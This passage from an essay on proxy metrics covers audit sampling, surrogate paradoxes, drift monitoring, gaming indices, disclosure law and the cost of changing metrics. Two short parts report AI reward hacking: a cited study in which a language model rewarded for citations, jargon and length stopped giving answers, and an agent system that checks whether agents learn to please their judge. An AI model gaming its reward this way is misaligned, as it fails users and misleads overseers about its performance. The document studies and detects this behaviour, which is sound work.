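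Because well-being is so hard to detect, companies tend to judge a new proxy by whether people keep using the platform. Retention is a better test than clicks, because people who feel cheated by a headline may eventually leave. But people also return to things they wish they could give up, and a company that earns money from each visit has little reason to find out how many of its users do so.

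## Methods for detecting divergence

The goal is slow or expensive to observe, so an operator who wants to catch a failing proxy before capture has to measure the goal in a sample of cases and compare the results with the proxy's scores. Signs that are easier to observe, such as a sudden change in the scores, can help the operator decide when to take a larger sample, but they can't replace sampling.

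### How many cases to audit

Suppose that in its first year the welfare agency's score had a correlation of 0.6 with need, as measured by spending diaries. The agency wants to know whether the correlation has since fallen to 0.4. Statisticians usually compare two correlations with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

because the random error in z is roughly normal and has a variance of 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. A correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.693 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.424, which leaves a gap of 0.27. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 per cent significance level, the gap must be 2.8 times its standard error, which is √(2/(n − 3)). The agency therefore needs about 220 diaries in each period.

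Catching the decline earlier requires more diaries. To detect a fall from 0.6 to 0.5, the agency would need about 760 in each period. With 500 a year, it could reliably detect a fall to about 0.47.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the relation again on the same reference cases and calculating an uncertainty interval for the change. If the agency collected only 100 diaries a year and the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the change in Fisher's z would be 0.21, with a margin of error of 0.28, so the score might not have got any worse.

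### Which cases to audit

If the agency sent diaries only to families that receive the grant, whose addresses it already has, a score that still tracks need would appear to be failing. If scores and need are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation among the top third of scores is only about 0.37. These families all have fairly high scores, so differences in score explain less of the variation in their need.

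Auditing only grant recipients in both years would make the comparison fair but inefficient. If the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the whole population, it would fall from 0.37 to about 0.23 among recipients, and the agency would need roughly 630 diaries in each period to detect the change. The agency would do better to sample households at random across all scores. It can include extra households near the threshold, where decisions are most doubtful, as long as it gives them less weight when calculating the correlation.

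Divergence is harder for lenders to detect because they can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. To learn about the full range of applicants, a lender has to approve a small random share of those it would normally reject.

The audit measure must also show how the proxy fails. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They also tracked a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50 per cent to 7 per cent, mostly because the model's answers grew so long that they hit a length limit before reaching a yes or no.

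The true reward barely showed that the model had mostly stopped answering. Before training, the model got 50 per cent of the test questions right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2 per cent right and 3.7 per cent wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The rolling correlation between the two rewards hovered around zero during training, so there was no earlier period of high correlation from which to detect a decline. Counting missing answers would have revealed the problem, since the share of responses that contained an answer fell from 90 to 11 per cent. A welfare agency should similarly count the families that don't return their diaries.

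### When a proxy predicts people but misjudges changes

Even a proxy that correlates strongly with the outcome can mislead an operator who is deciding whether to make a change. Medical researchers face this problem with surrogates, early measurements that stand in for a slower outcome, such as white blood cell counts in place of AIDS deaths. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises the surrogate, and a higher surrogate leads to a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that neither a strong correlation nor a proven causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome is enough to rule out the paradox.

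In an invented example, a video service has 100 users, all of whom are more likely to renew their subscriptions if they watch more. A new ranking leads 80 of them to watch 10 minutes more a week, which raises each one's chance of renewing by 0.1 percentage points. The other 20 watch 20 minutes less a week, which cuts each one's chance by 4 points. Average viewing rises by 4 minutes a week, but the average chance of renewing falls by 0.72 points.

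Three conditions together exclude the paradox, according to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026):

1. People with higher values of the surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment raises the surrogate throughout its distribution, and not just on average.
3. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

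Gaming breaks the third condition. If misleading titles produce the extra viewing, people enjoy an hour of viewing less under the new ranking than under the old one. To check this condition, the operator needs outcomes for people who experienced the change, so older data can't show whether it holds for a new kind of change. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites recent work that bounds the share of people who could be harmed despite a good surrogate result.

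### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of experiments can check how well each candidate proxy would have predicted their long-term results. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 experiments on an industrial recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

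quality = ρ / √(1 + noise/signal).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and noise is the random error in measuring that effect.

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has ρ = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 4, while proxy B has ρ = 0.6 and a ratio of 0.5. B has the higher quality, 0.49 against 0.40. In an experiment with ten times as many users, both ratios fall by a factor of ten, and A has the higher quality, 0.76 against 0.59.

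Raw correlations between two metrics across past experiments can be much too high, because the same users produce both measurements. If an experiment happens to put more enthusiasts in one group, that group will have more clicks and more return visits. In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' synthetic examples, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the noise has twice the variance and a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of 0.53. Their method estimates the noise within each experiment and removes it.

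Their combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30 on experiments held back for testing, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. By their formula, a proxy of that quality moves in the same direction as the true effect about 60 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. Many of the errors probably concern changes that make little difference either way, but the result is still modest for a company with so much data.

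The method also assumes that future experiments will resemble past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit settings that change a lot. Gaming changes the setting in this way, so an operator should recalculate a proxy's quality from recent experiments to see whether it is falling.

Sometimes the operator can measure the goal during the experiment, but too imprecisely to rely on that measure alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) combines the goal and the proxy for a Netflix programme that aims to get people to play more titles and uses clicks as the proxy. In 15 tests with 50 variants, about 60 per cent of variants had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25 per cent for plays. In a typical test, with 5 million people in each group, the best combination gave 52 per cent of the weight to clicks and 48 per cent to plays.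 In the largest tests, with 25 million people in each group, the weight on plays rose to about 90 per cent.

An operator who looks only at the proxy can make more mistakes as tests get larger. When Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the goal, larger tests led to more approvals because they detected real effects on the proxy that were irrelevant to the goal. On the Netflix data, though, he estimates that relying on clicks alone would still have produced better results than relying on plays alone.

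### A reliability score that almost anything could pass

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a single score for the reliability of a proxy in online experiments. The score gives 60 per cent of its weight to correlation (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), 20 per cent to how often the proxy and the long-term outcome move in the same direction, and 20 per cent to consistency across groups of users. Amudala tested it on 80 experiments simulated from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on short videos. The best proxies scored 0.80 and 0.62, and decisions based on them agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4 per cent of the time.

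That agreement means very little, because someone who knew the long-term outcomes would have approved all 50 changes in the advertising data and 29 of the 30 in the video data. A manager who approved everything without looking would have done equally well. One advertising proxy scored 0.65 and had a perfect record of decisions, even though its correlation with the long-term effects was slightly negative (about −0.16). Choosing the proxy with the highest correlation gave the same results as using the new score.

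The advertising experiments were also random slices of a single trial, so they all tested the same change. Amudala says that real collections of varied experiments would be a stronger test. His check across groups is sensible because it can reveal users hidden by the average, as in the video service example. The proxy gave the wrong direction of effect in 13 per cent of group results in the advertising data and 68 per cent in the video data. Some of these reversals will be due to chance, since he did not correct for so many comparisons.

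### Holdout groups

A platform can check its proxy by keeping a random holdout group on the old system for a year or more, then comparing the gains the proxy predicted with the combined effect on the goal of all the changes made in that time.

Suppose a platform launches 20 changes in a year, and the proxy predicts that each will raise the share of users who stay by 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 2 points. If the measured gain at the end of the year is only 0.5 points, three-quarters of the predicted gain is missing. Part of the shortfall may arise because managers tend to approve changes whose test results were inflated by chance. A shortfall that grows every year is a better sign that the proxy is failing.

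The holdout group has to be large. If 80 per cent of users normally stay, it needs about 50,000 people to detect a difference of half a percentage point, even when the comparison group is far bigger. The method also misses changes in what publishers post, for the same reason that Facebook's test of its points for interaction did.

### Monitoring while outcomes are delayed

A bank may not learn for weeks or months that a payment was fraudulent. In the meantime it can watch for changes in the inputs to its model. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each band of scores with the share in a reference period:

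PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the shares of low, middle and high scores change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 30, 30 and 40 per cent, the population stability index is 0.24. Banks commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that this rule has no theoretical basis or known error rate.

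Solozobov tested a combined monitor on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5 per cent were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and altered the data from the next five 30-day periods in different ways. The monitor detected a change in all five periods when he added noise to three of the inputs, and also when he altered inputs and outcomes together. It detected nothing in any period when he changed only the outcomes, by relabelling more and more frauds as legitimate.

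The last result was certain in advance, because the monitor tracked only the inputs and the model's predictions, and the experiment changed neither. It is still a useful warning, since subprime mortgage models failed in a similar way when borrowers with the same credit scores became more likely to default.

The alarms can also be unnecessary. In the first period with noisy inputs, the model scored 0.179 on a standard measure of fraud detection, compared with 0.178 without the noise. By the fifth period it was somewhat worse, at 0.123 compared with 0.142. An alarm from such a monitor is a reason to audit some cases, but does not by itself justify replacing the model.

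Solozobov implemented three of the seven types of monitor he describes, and some of the others use information about outcomes. One of these estimates final results from early ones. If customers normally report 40 per cent of frauds within a month, it would estimate 500 frauds in total from 200 reports in the first month. But if criminals switch to victims who rarely check their accounts, and only 25 per cent of frauds are reported in the first month, the true total would be 800. He concludes that operators still need to check true outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence they can tolerate.

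### Measuring how easily people could game a system

An operator can also look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* proposes ways to do this when several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Its "Price of Gaming" is the share of the benefit lost to gaming. If the model finds 80 per cent of tumours when every hospital is honest and 60 per cent when some tune their contributions to a public test, the Price of Gaming is (80 − 60)/80, or 0.25.

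A second index measures manipulability as the largest ratio, across possible actions, of the gain in the metric to the gain in real benefit. The formula adds a small constant to the gain in real benefit to avoid dividing by zero. If a hospital can gain 5 points on the test without finding any more tumours, the index is 50 with a constant of 0.1 and 500 with a constant of 0.01. An operator can therefore use the index to compare two designs with the same constant, but there is no natural threshold above which a design counts as dangerous.

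The operator can estimate these indices by writing programs that either behave honestly or game the metric, and running them in a simulation. Records of past gaming can provide a lower limit. The researchers report that simulations and an experiment on a small image dataset matched their predictions, but they had programmed the gaming themselves, and such a test can't detect tricks that nobody has thought of.

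They also suggest switching automatically to stricter auditing when three signs appear at once: falling participation, unstable participation, and suspicious incidents that seem to be connected. The system returns to normal only once the danger has clearly passed, to avoid switching back and forth. One weakness is that people who profit from gaming have no reason to leave, so participation may not fall.

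*Qualixar OS* (2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents in which language models judge the agents' work. Software checks for signs that the agents are learning to please a particular judge, such as a gap of more than 0.15 between stated confidence and actual accuracy over 50 evaluations. At a medium level of risk, the system changes the judge, and at a high level it discards the round and repeats it with a new panel.

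The designers chose the thresholds to limit false alarms. If true accuracy and confidence are both 70 per cent, chance alone will produce a gap between measured accuracy and confidence that reaches the threshold in about one in 50 sets of 50 evaluations. A false alarm hardly matters when a replacement takes seconds, but a welfare agency that has to interview the whole country again needs much stronger evidence.

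### A procedure for the welfare agency

The agency first has to decide how far it will let the score's correlation with need fall. If scores are normally distributed, the advantage of using the score over choosing families at random is proportional to this correlation, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the benefit. Suppose that this fall takes six years and that a new list costs as much as 1.3 years of a fresh list's benefit. Under the earlier model of how long to keep a proxy, the best time to replace the list is then when the correlation reaches 0.3.

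But the agency must start work before then. If it needs four years to prepare a list and interview everyone, as Colombia did, it must begin after two years, when the correlation is still about 0.48. A sample of 500 diaries a year is just large enough to detect the fall to that level.

| What to measure | How often | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and answers, by district and interviewer | Monthly | Stability index above 0.2, or bunching at the threshold | Audit extra cases there | Agency's analysts |
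| 500 diaries from random households | Yearly | Correlation of 0.51 or lower | Repeat with a new sample | Independent statistics office |
| 500 more diaries | After a warning | Second result also 0.51 or lower | Start preparing a new list | Automatic, under a published rule |
| Yearly diaries while the new list is in preparation | Yearly | Correlation approaching 0.3 | Switch as soon as the list is ready | Minister, who must publish reasons for any delay |

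A result of 0.51 is the highest that would differ significantly from a baseline of 0.6 with samples of this size. Even if the score never got worse, ten yearly checks would have up to a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The second sample prevents most false alarms from leading to an expensive replacement. It does not help if the baseline was too high by chance, so the agency should collect extra diaries in the first year.

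Before writing the new list, the agency also has to find out why the correlation fell, because a change in the economy requires different items from a change in what families hide. The statistics office should run the diaries because the agency has an interest in reporting success. Publishing the rule in advance leaves less room to argue, as people have over plug-in hybrids, about whether to act once the audit has found a gap.

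This procedure combines methods that researchers have tested separately, if at all, and its numbers depend on an assumed rate of decline. After collecting diaries for a few years, the agency could replace that assumption with its own estimate.

### When the audit has consequences

One possible objection is that the diaries become a target as soon as they can trigger a new list. To keep the present list, families that do well under it would have a reason to make their diaries agree with their scores.

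A single family has very little reason to misreport in its diary, because one diary in 500 hardly changes the correlation and the family's own grant doesn't depend on it. The incentive is stronger where a few large agents supply the data, as with carmakers or hospitals, because each of them can move the result. It is strongest when the audit affects individuals. The freelance marketplace's private ratings began to inflate once future employers could see them, but slowly enough to remain useful for some time.

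Using several independent checks can catch false claims that a single check would miss. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proves that if K independent checks each catch a false claim with probability s, and being caught removes the profit, the share of claims that people can profitably falsify is at most (1 − s)^K. Three checks that each catch half of all false claims lower this limit to 12.5 per cent.

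It is difficult to make the checks independent of one another. If the agency uses an interview, a diary and a home visit, a family that keeps its motorcycle at a cousin's house may pass all three, and the limit stays near 50 per cent. The agency would learn more by comparing the diaries with something families don't report themselves, such as electricity use, in a small sample whose results don't affect any decisions. If the score still correlates with the diaries but no longer with electricity use, the diaries may have become unreliable too.

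## Law, fairness and cost: what limits a public body that wants to change its proxy

A welfare agency that decides to replace its list must do so lawfully. Applicants may have a right to know how the agency scored them, which makes a new list hard to keep secret. A new list will also take grants away from some families who did nothing wrong.

### Does disclosure lead to gaming?

Operators often say they must hide a formula to stop people gaming it. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) lists secrecy among several ways to counter gaming, along with changing the formula often, collecting more data and relying on traits that people can't easily alter. The law can rule out some of these. One set of American police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on motorways listed signs such as a key ring with only one key, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Once drug rings learn the signs,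 their drivers can tidy their cars and carry more keys. The police can't hide their reasons, because they must explain every arrest and most stops and searches, and the constitution forbids them from using random stops to confuse the couriers. They can still change the signs they look for, or use dogs to detect a smell that couriers can't easily avoid.

The law may sometimes require a public body to change its proxy. If couriers start to avoid a known smuggling route, police who keep stopping cars there will mostly stop innocent people, and may violate their rights. Bambauer and Zarsky add that if people game an American agency's scores badly enough, its decisions could fail the legal test that they not be "arbitrary" or "capricious", though courts usually apply that test leniently.

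In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) respond to the case for secrecy by arguing that the danger of gaming is overstated. They argue that disclosure does harm only if the proxy is loosely tied to what the operator wants to know, people can alter it easily enough, and their alterations lead to wrong decisions. Someone who pays off her debts to improve her credit score meets the second condition but not the third, because she has become a safer borrower. In an earlier version, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), they criticize Bambauer and Zarsky for hardly discussing when disclosure leads to gaming. The two sides disagree less than this criticism suggests, since Bambauer and Zarsky set out to classify the possible moves, not to defend secrecy.

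Cofone and Strandburg also argue that people can rarely falsify the data directly, so they have to change the behaviour behind it. This is plausible for a credit bureau that gets its data from banks, but much less so for a welfare agency that relies on what applicants tell an interviewer. Indonesian families could deny owning a television without giving it up, and Colombian officials could write down false answers.

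In the experiment with Kenyan phone users, disclosing an ordinary formula made it less accurate, but using a formula designed to withstand gaming avoided most of the loss. This supports another of Cofone and Strandburg's points, that operators can often make a formula harder to game instead of hiding it. Cofone and Strandburg also suspect that some operators exaggerate the threat of gaming because they benefit from secrecy. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a theoretical paper, also finds that a firm gains by disclosing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions.

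An operator can also disclose part of a system. Cofone and Strandburg cite the discussion site Reddit, which published its code except for a small component that protected its voting from spam bots. The welfare agency could publish its questions and the reasons for asking them, but not the points it gives each answer. Manheim warns that secrecy makes a metric seem less fair, so people may trust the agency less even if it has a good reason to keep the points secret.

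Computer security offers only limited guidance on how much to disclose about a metric. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* recommends similar openness for AI, but lists metrics among four areas where the comparison becomes difficult. It finds no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know its full details.

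van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further than any of these and proposes, as a deliberately speculative idea, that people should have a right to game systems in areas such as insurance, health and welfare. Gaming may be the only protest open to someone whom a formula has misjudged. But if the welfare agency has a fixed budget, a family that games its way into the programme takes the place of another, which may be poorer. A right of appeal would help the misjudged family without creating this problem.

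### A phone contract in Vienna

European law gives people some right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The credit company told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

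In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts that a Viennese court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

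The European judges required an explanation that the person can understand. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people could not follow it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

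The judgment restricts secrecy without requiring anyone to publish a formula, but individual explanations can reveal a simple one. Suppose the welfare agency's list has 25 items, each worth a fixed number of points, and every refusal letter tells the family how one item affected its score. Twenty-five letters about different items would reveal the whole list. An agency that refuses thousands of families a year could not expect to keep its list secret for long, so it would have to rely more on replacing the list or choosing items that families cannot easily hide.

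The judgment does not require monitoring or limit how often an operator may change a rule. But an explanation must describe the rule the operator applied to the person concerned, so an operator that changes its formula every year has to keep each old version and the data it used. Niu usefully proposes that welfare systems log, for each case, which data they used, excluded or cut short, with a standard code for the reason.

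Governments have one way to avoid these duties. The General Data Protection Regulation, the law at issue in the case, lets a member state pass a law restricting the right to an explanation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, and social security is among the permitted purposes. A parliament could therefore protect part of a welfare formula from disclosure, but the agency could not do so on its own.

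### Houston's teachers

Before the European case, an American court considered scores that employees could not check. Houston's school district used a private company's formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' union to take its claim to trial, because teachers who could not verify their scores might not have had a fair procedure. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

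The judge rejected the argument that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be a rational basis for decisions. The ruling therefore restricts secrecy but offers little protection against capture, since a teacher could verify every step of a calculation based on a test that no longer measured learning. It doesn't bind other courts or require monitoring.

The case also shows why changing a score midway can be hard. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's scores.

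### Duties to monitor

Three newer sets of rules do require monitoring. The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who gets public benefits or credit. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers American federal agencies that use AI as a main basis for decisions with serious effects. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments.

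| Rule | Monitoring | Secrecy | Changing the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | People can ask what part the system played in a decision | A major change that the supplier had not planned requires a new assessment |
| M-25-21 | Agencies must look for worsening performance and harmful effects | Agencies must offer a way to appeal but need not publish formulas | Agencies must stop using systems that don't meet the minimum practices, unless they have a waiver |
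| Canada's directive | Departments must check outcomes on a schedule | Departments must explain decisions and publish an impact assessment | Departments must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change |

The EU duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefits and credit.

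None of the three requires operators to measure the goal independently. A hospital that monitored only how well the American health care algorithm predicted costs would have found nothing wrong, even though the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. An agency could meet a duty to monitor by checking that its data are accurate and its scores are stable, without collecting a spending diary.

The rules also differ in which formulas they cover. The AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not apply to a points list that officials drew up by hand, or to Robodebt's division of a year's income by 26. Canada's directive covers such simple rules, which is sensible because Robodebt did great harm without any machine learning.

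The AI Act's most useful feature for rotation is its distinction between planned and unplanned changes. A supplier that describes future changes in its first assessment can avoid repeating the assessment each time. An operator who expects to replace a proxy should therefore set out in advance what will change and how it will test the new version. However, the Act also gives some operators a reason to keep an old formula, because many systems already in use when its duties begin will be exempt until somebody changes their design significantly. Public authorities must eventually comply even if they change nothing.

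### What a change costs

Different families will qualify under different lists, even if the lists are equally accurate. Suppose the welfare agency pays a third of all households, and its old and new lists each have a correlation of 0.6 with need. If the errors in the two lists are unrelated and everything is normally distributed, about 52 per cent of current recipients will lose their grants under the new list, even if none of them lied and their circumstances haven't changed. In practice the lists would probably share some items, but even if their scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 28 per cent of recipients will lose their grants.

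Some of the newcomers will be poor families whom the old list missed, so the change is not unfair overall, but it will still seem arbitrary to the families who lose their grants. The agency could keep paying them for a year, but in the first case this would add 52 per cent to that year's grants. It could instead phase in the new list, as Medicare did with its new payment model.

A new list also makes it harder for the agency to tell whether poverty is rising or falling. Suppose the average score falls from 52 to 46 in the year of the change. To find out how much of the fall comes from the list, the agency could score 400 random households on both the old and new lists. If the difference between a household's two scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the agency could estimate the average gap between the lists to within about one point.

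The agency would still not know what caused the gap. The new items may be worth fewer points, or families may have learnt to hide the old ones. If the agency adds six points to every new score to keep the series continuous, it may carry the effect of years of gaming into the new figures. The spending diaries avoid this problem because they can continue unchanged while the list changes.

Testing the new list properly takes more diaries than checking the old one. If 50 of the 500 diaries come from farmers, and the score has a correlation of 0.6 with need among those 50, the true correlation for all farmers could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.75. The agency could therefore approve a list that works well on average but serves farmers badly.

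Rotation can also discourage honest effort. Suppose a hospital can earn an extra £300,000 a year by shortening its emergency waits. It could spend £1 million on new treatment rooms, or £100,000 on a way to falsify its records.

| How long the measure lasts | Profit from building rooms | Profit from falsifying records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | £500,000 | £1,400,000 |
| 3 years | −£100,000 | £800,000 |
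| 4 months | −£900,000 | £0 |

Falsifying pays better than building the rooms under both a five-year and a three-year measure, but some managers will refuse to do it. A five-year measure still gives these managers a financial reason to build. Switching to three years removes that reason, while cheating remains very profitable. The ministry would have to change its measure every four months to make cheating unprofitable by rotation alone. Bambauer and Zarsky note that countermoves to gaming have their own drawbacks and are unlikely to restore the accuracy a system would have without gaming.

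The example assumes that the rooms earn nothing under the next measure. If the ministry replaced the hospital's records with a survey asking patients how long they had waited, the rooms would still earn money and the falsified records would not. An operator can therefore protect people who improved in good faith by changing how it measures the goal without changing the goal. If it switches from waiting times to infection rates, it wastes part of the honest hospital's investment.

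### When the scored write the new rules

A replacement may also go wrong before anyone can game it if the people it will score help to design it. Lithuania funds research partly according to what universities publish. *Insular policy feedback* (Leiden Madtrics), the researchers' summary of their own study, follows that system from 2005 to 2022 using policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews.

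In the mid-2000s the Lithuanian government began to favour papers in journals listed by Web of Science, an international index. From 2009 the index added some Lithuanian universities' own journals, so universities could report more "international" papers while publishing at home. Policymakers responded with stricter numerical thresholds and eventually with lists of suspended journals whose papers would not count. Universities then offered their staff money for papers in highly ranked foreign journals, and researchers moved to new outlets.

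The researchers attribute this cycle partly to a small group of senior scientists who did research, ran institutions, judged other people's work and advised on policy. These scientists helped to choose each new metric, so they could shape the criteria to their own advantage and adapt almost immediately, and changing the metric did little to stop them. The researchers also point out that governments must justify how they spend public money, and a count of papers looks fair and is easy to defend. This helps to explain why officials kept replacing one count with another.

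The study is good evidence that a series of replacements can leave the underlying problem in place. It is weaker evidence that the overlap of roles was the cause, since it covers one small country and has no comparison with a similar system run by outsiders. Some of the later changes may also have been improvements. Papers in good foreign journals might well be better than those they replaced, which an independent review of a sample could settle but counts of papers can't.

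Excluding experts altogether would create other problems, because outsiders may not know which measures are easy to fake. A government could instead let scientists suggest measures while people with no stake in the funding choose among them. Niu suggests a similar separation for AI systems. A safety team independent of the developers could block a release over unresolved problems such as "metric drift" or a gap between the proxy and the real safety goal. To show its independence, the team would record its decisions, including releases it had delayed or blocked.

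Nobody seems to have tested this proposal, and the record could itself become a target. A team that wanted to look independent could block a few trivial releases each year and approve the important ones.

For a public body, a larger weakness is that the power to block applies only to new releases. If the welfare agency's current list is failing and an independent office blocks an imperfect replacement, the failing list stays in use. The office would also need the power to set an end date for the old list. The agency would need a fallback, such as a lottery among all households above a lower threshold, in case no acceptable replacement was ready by then.
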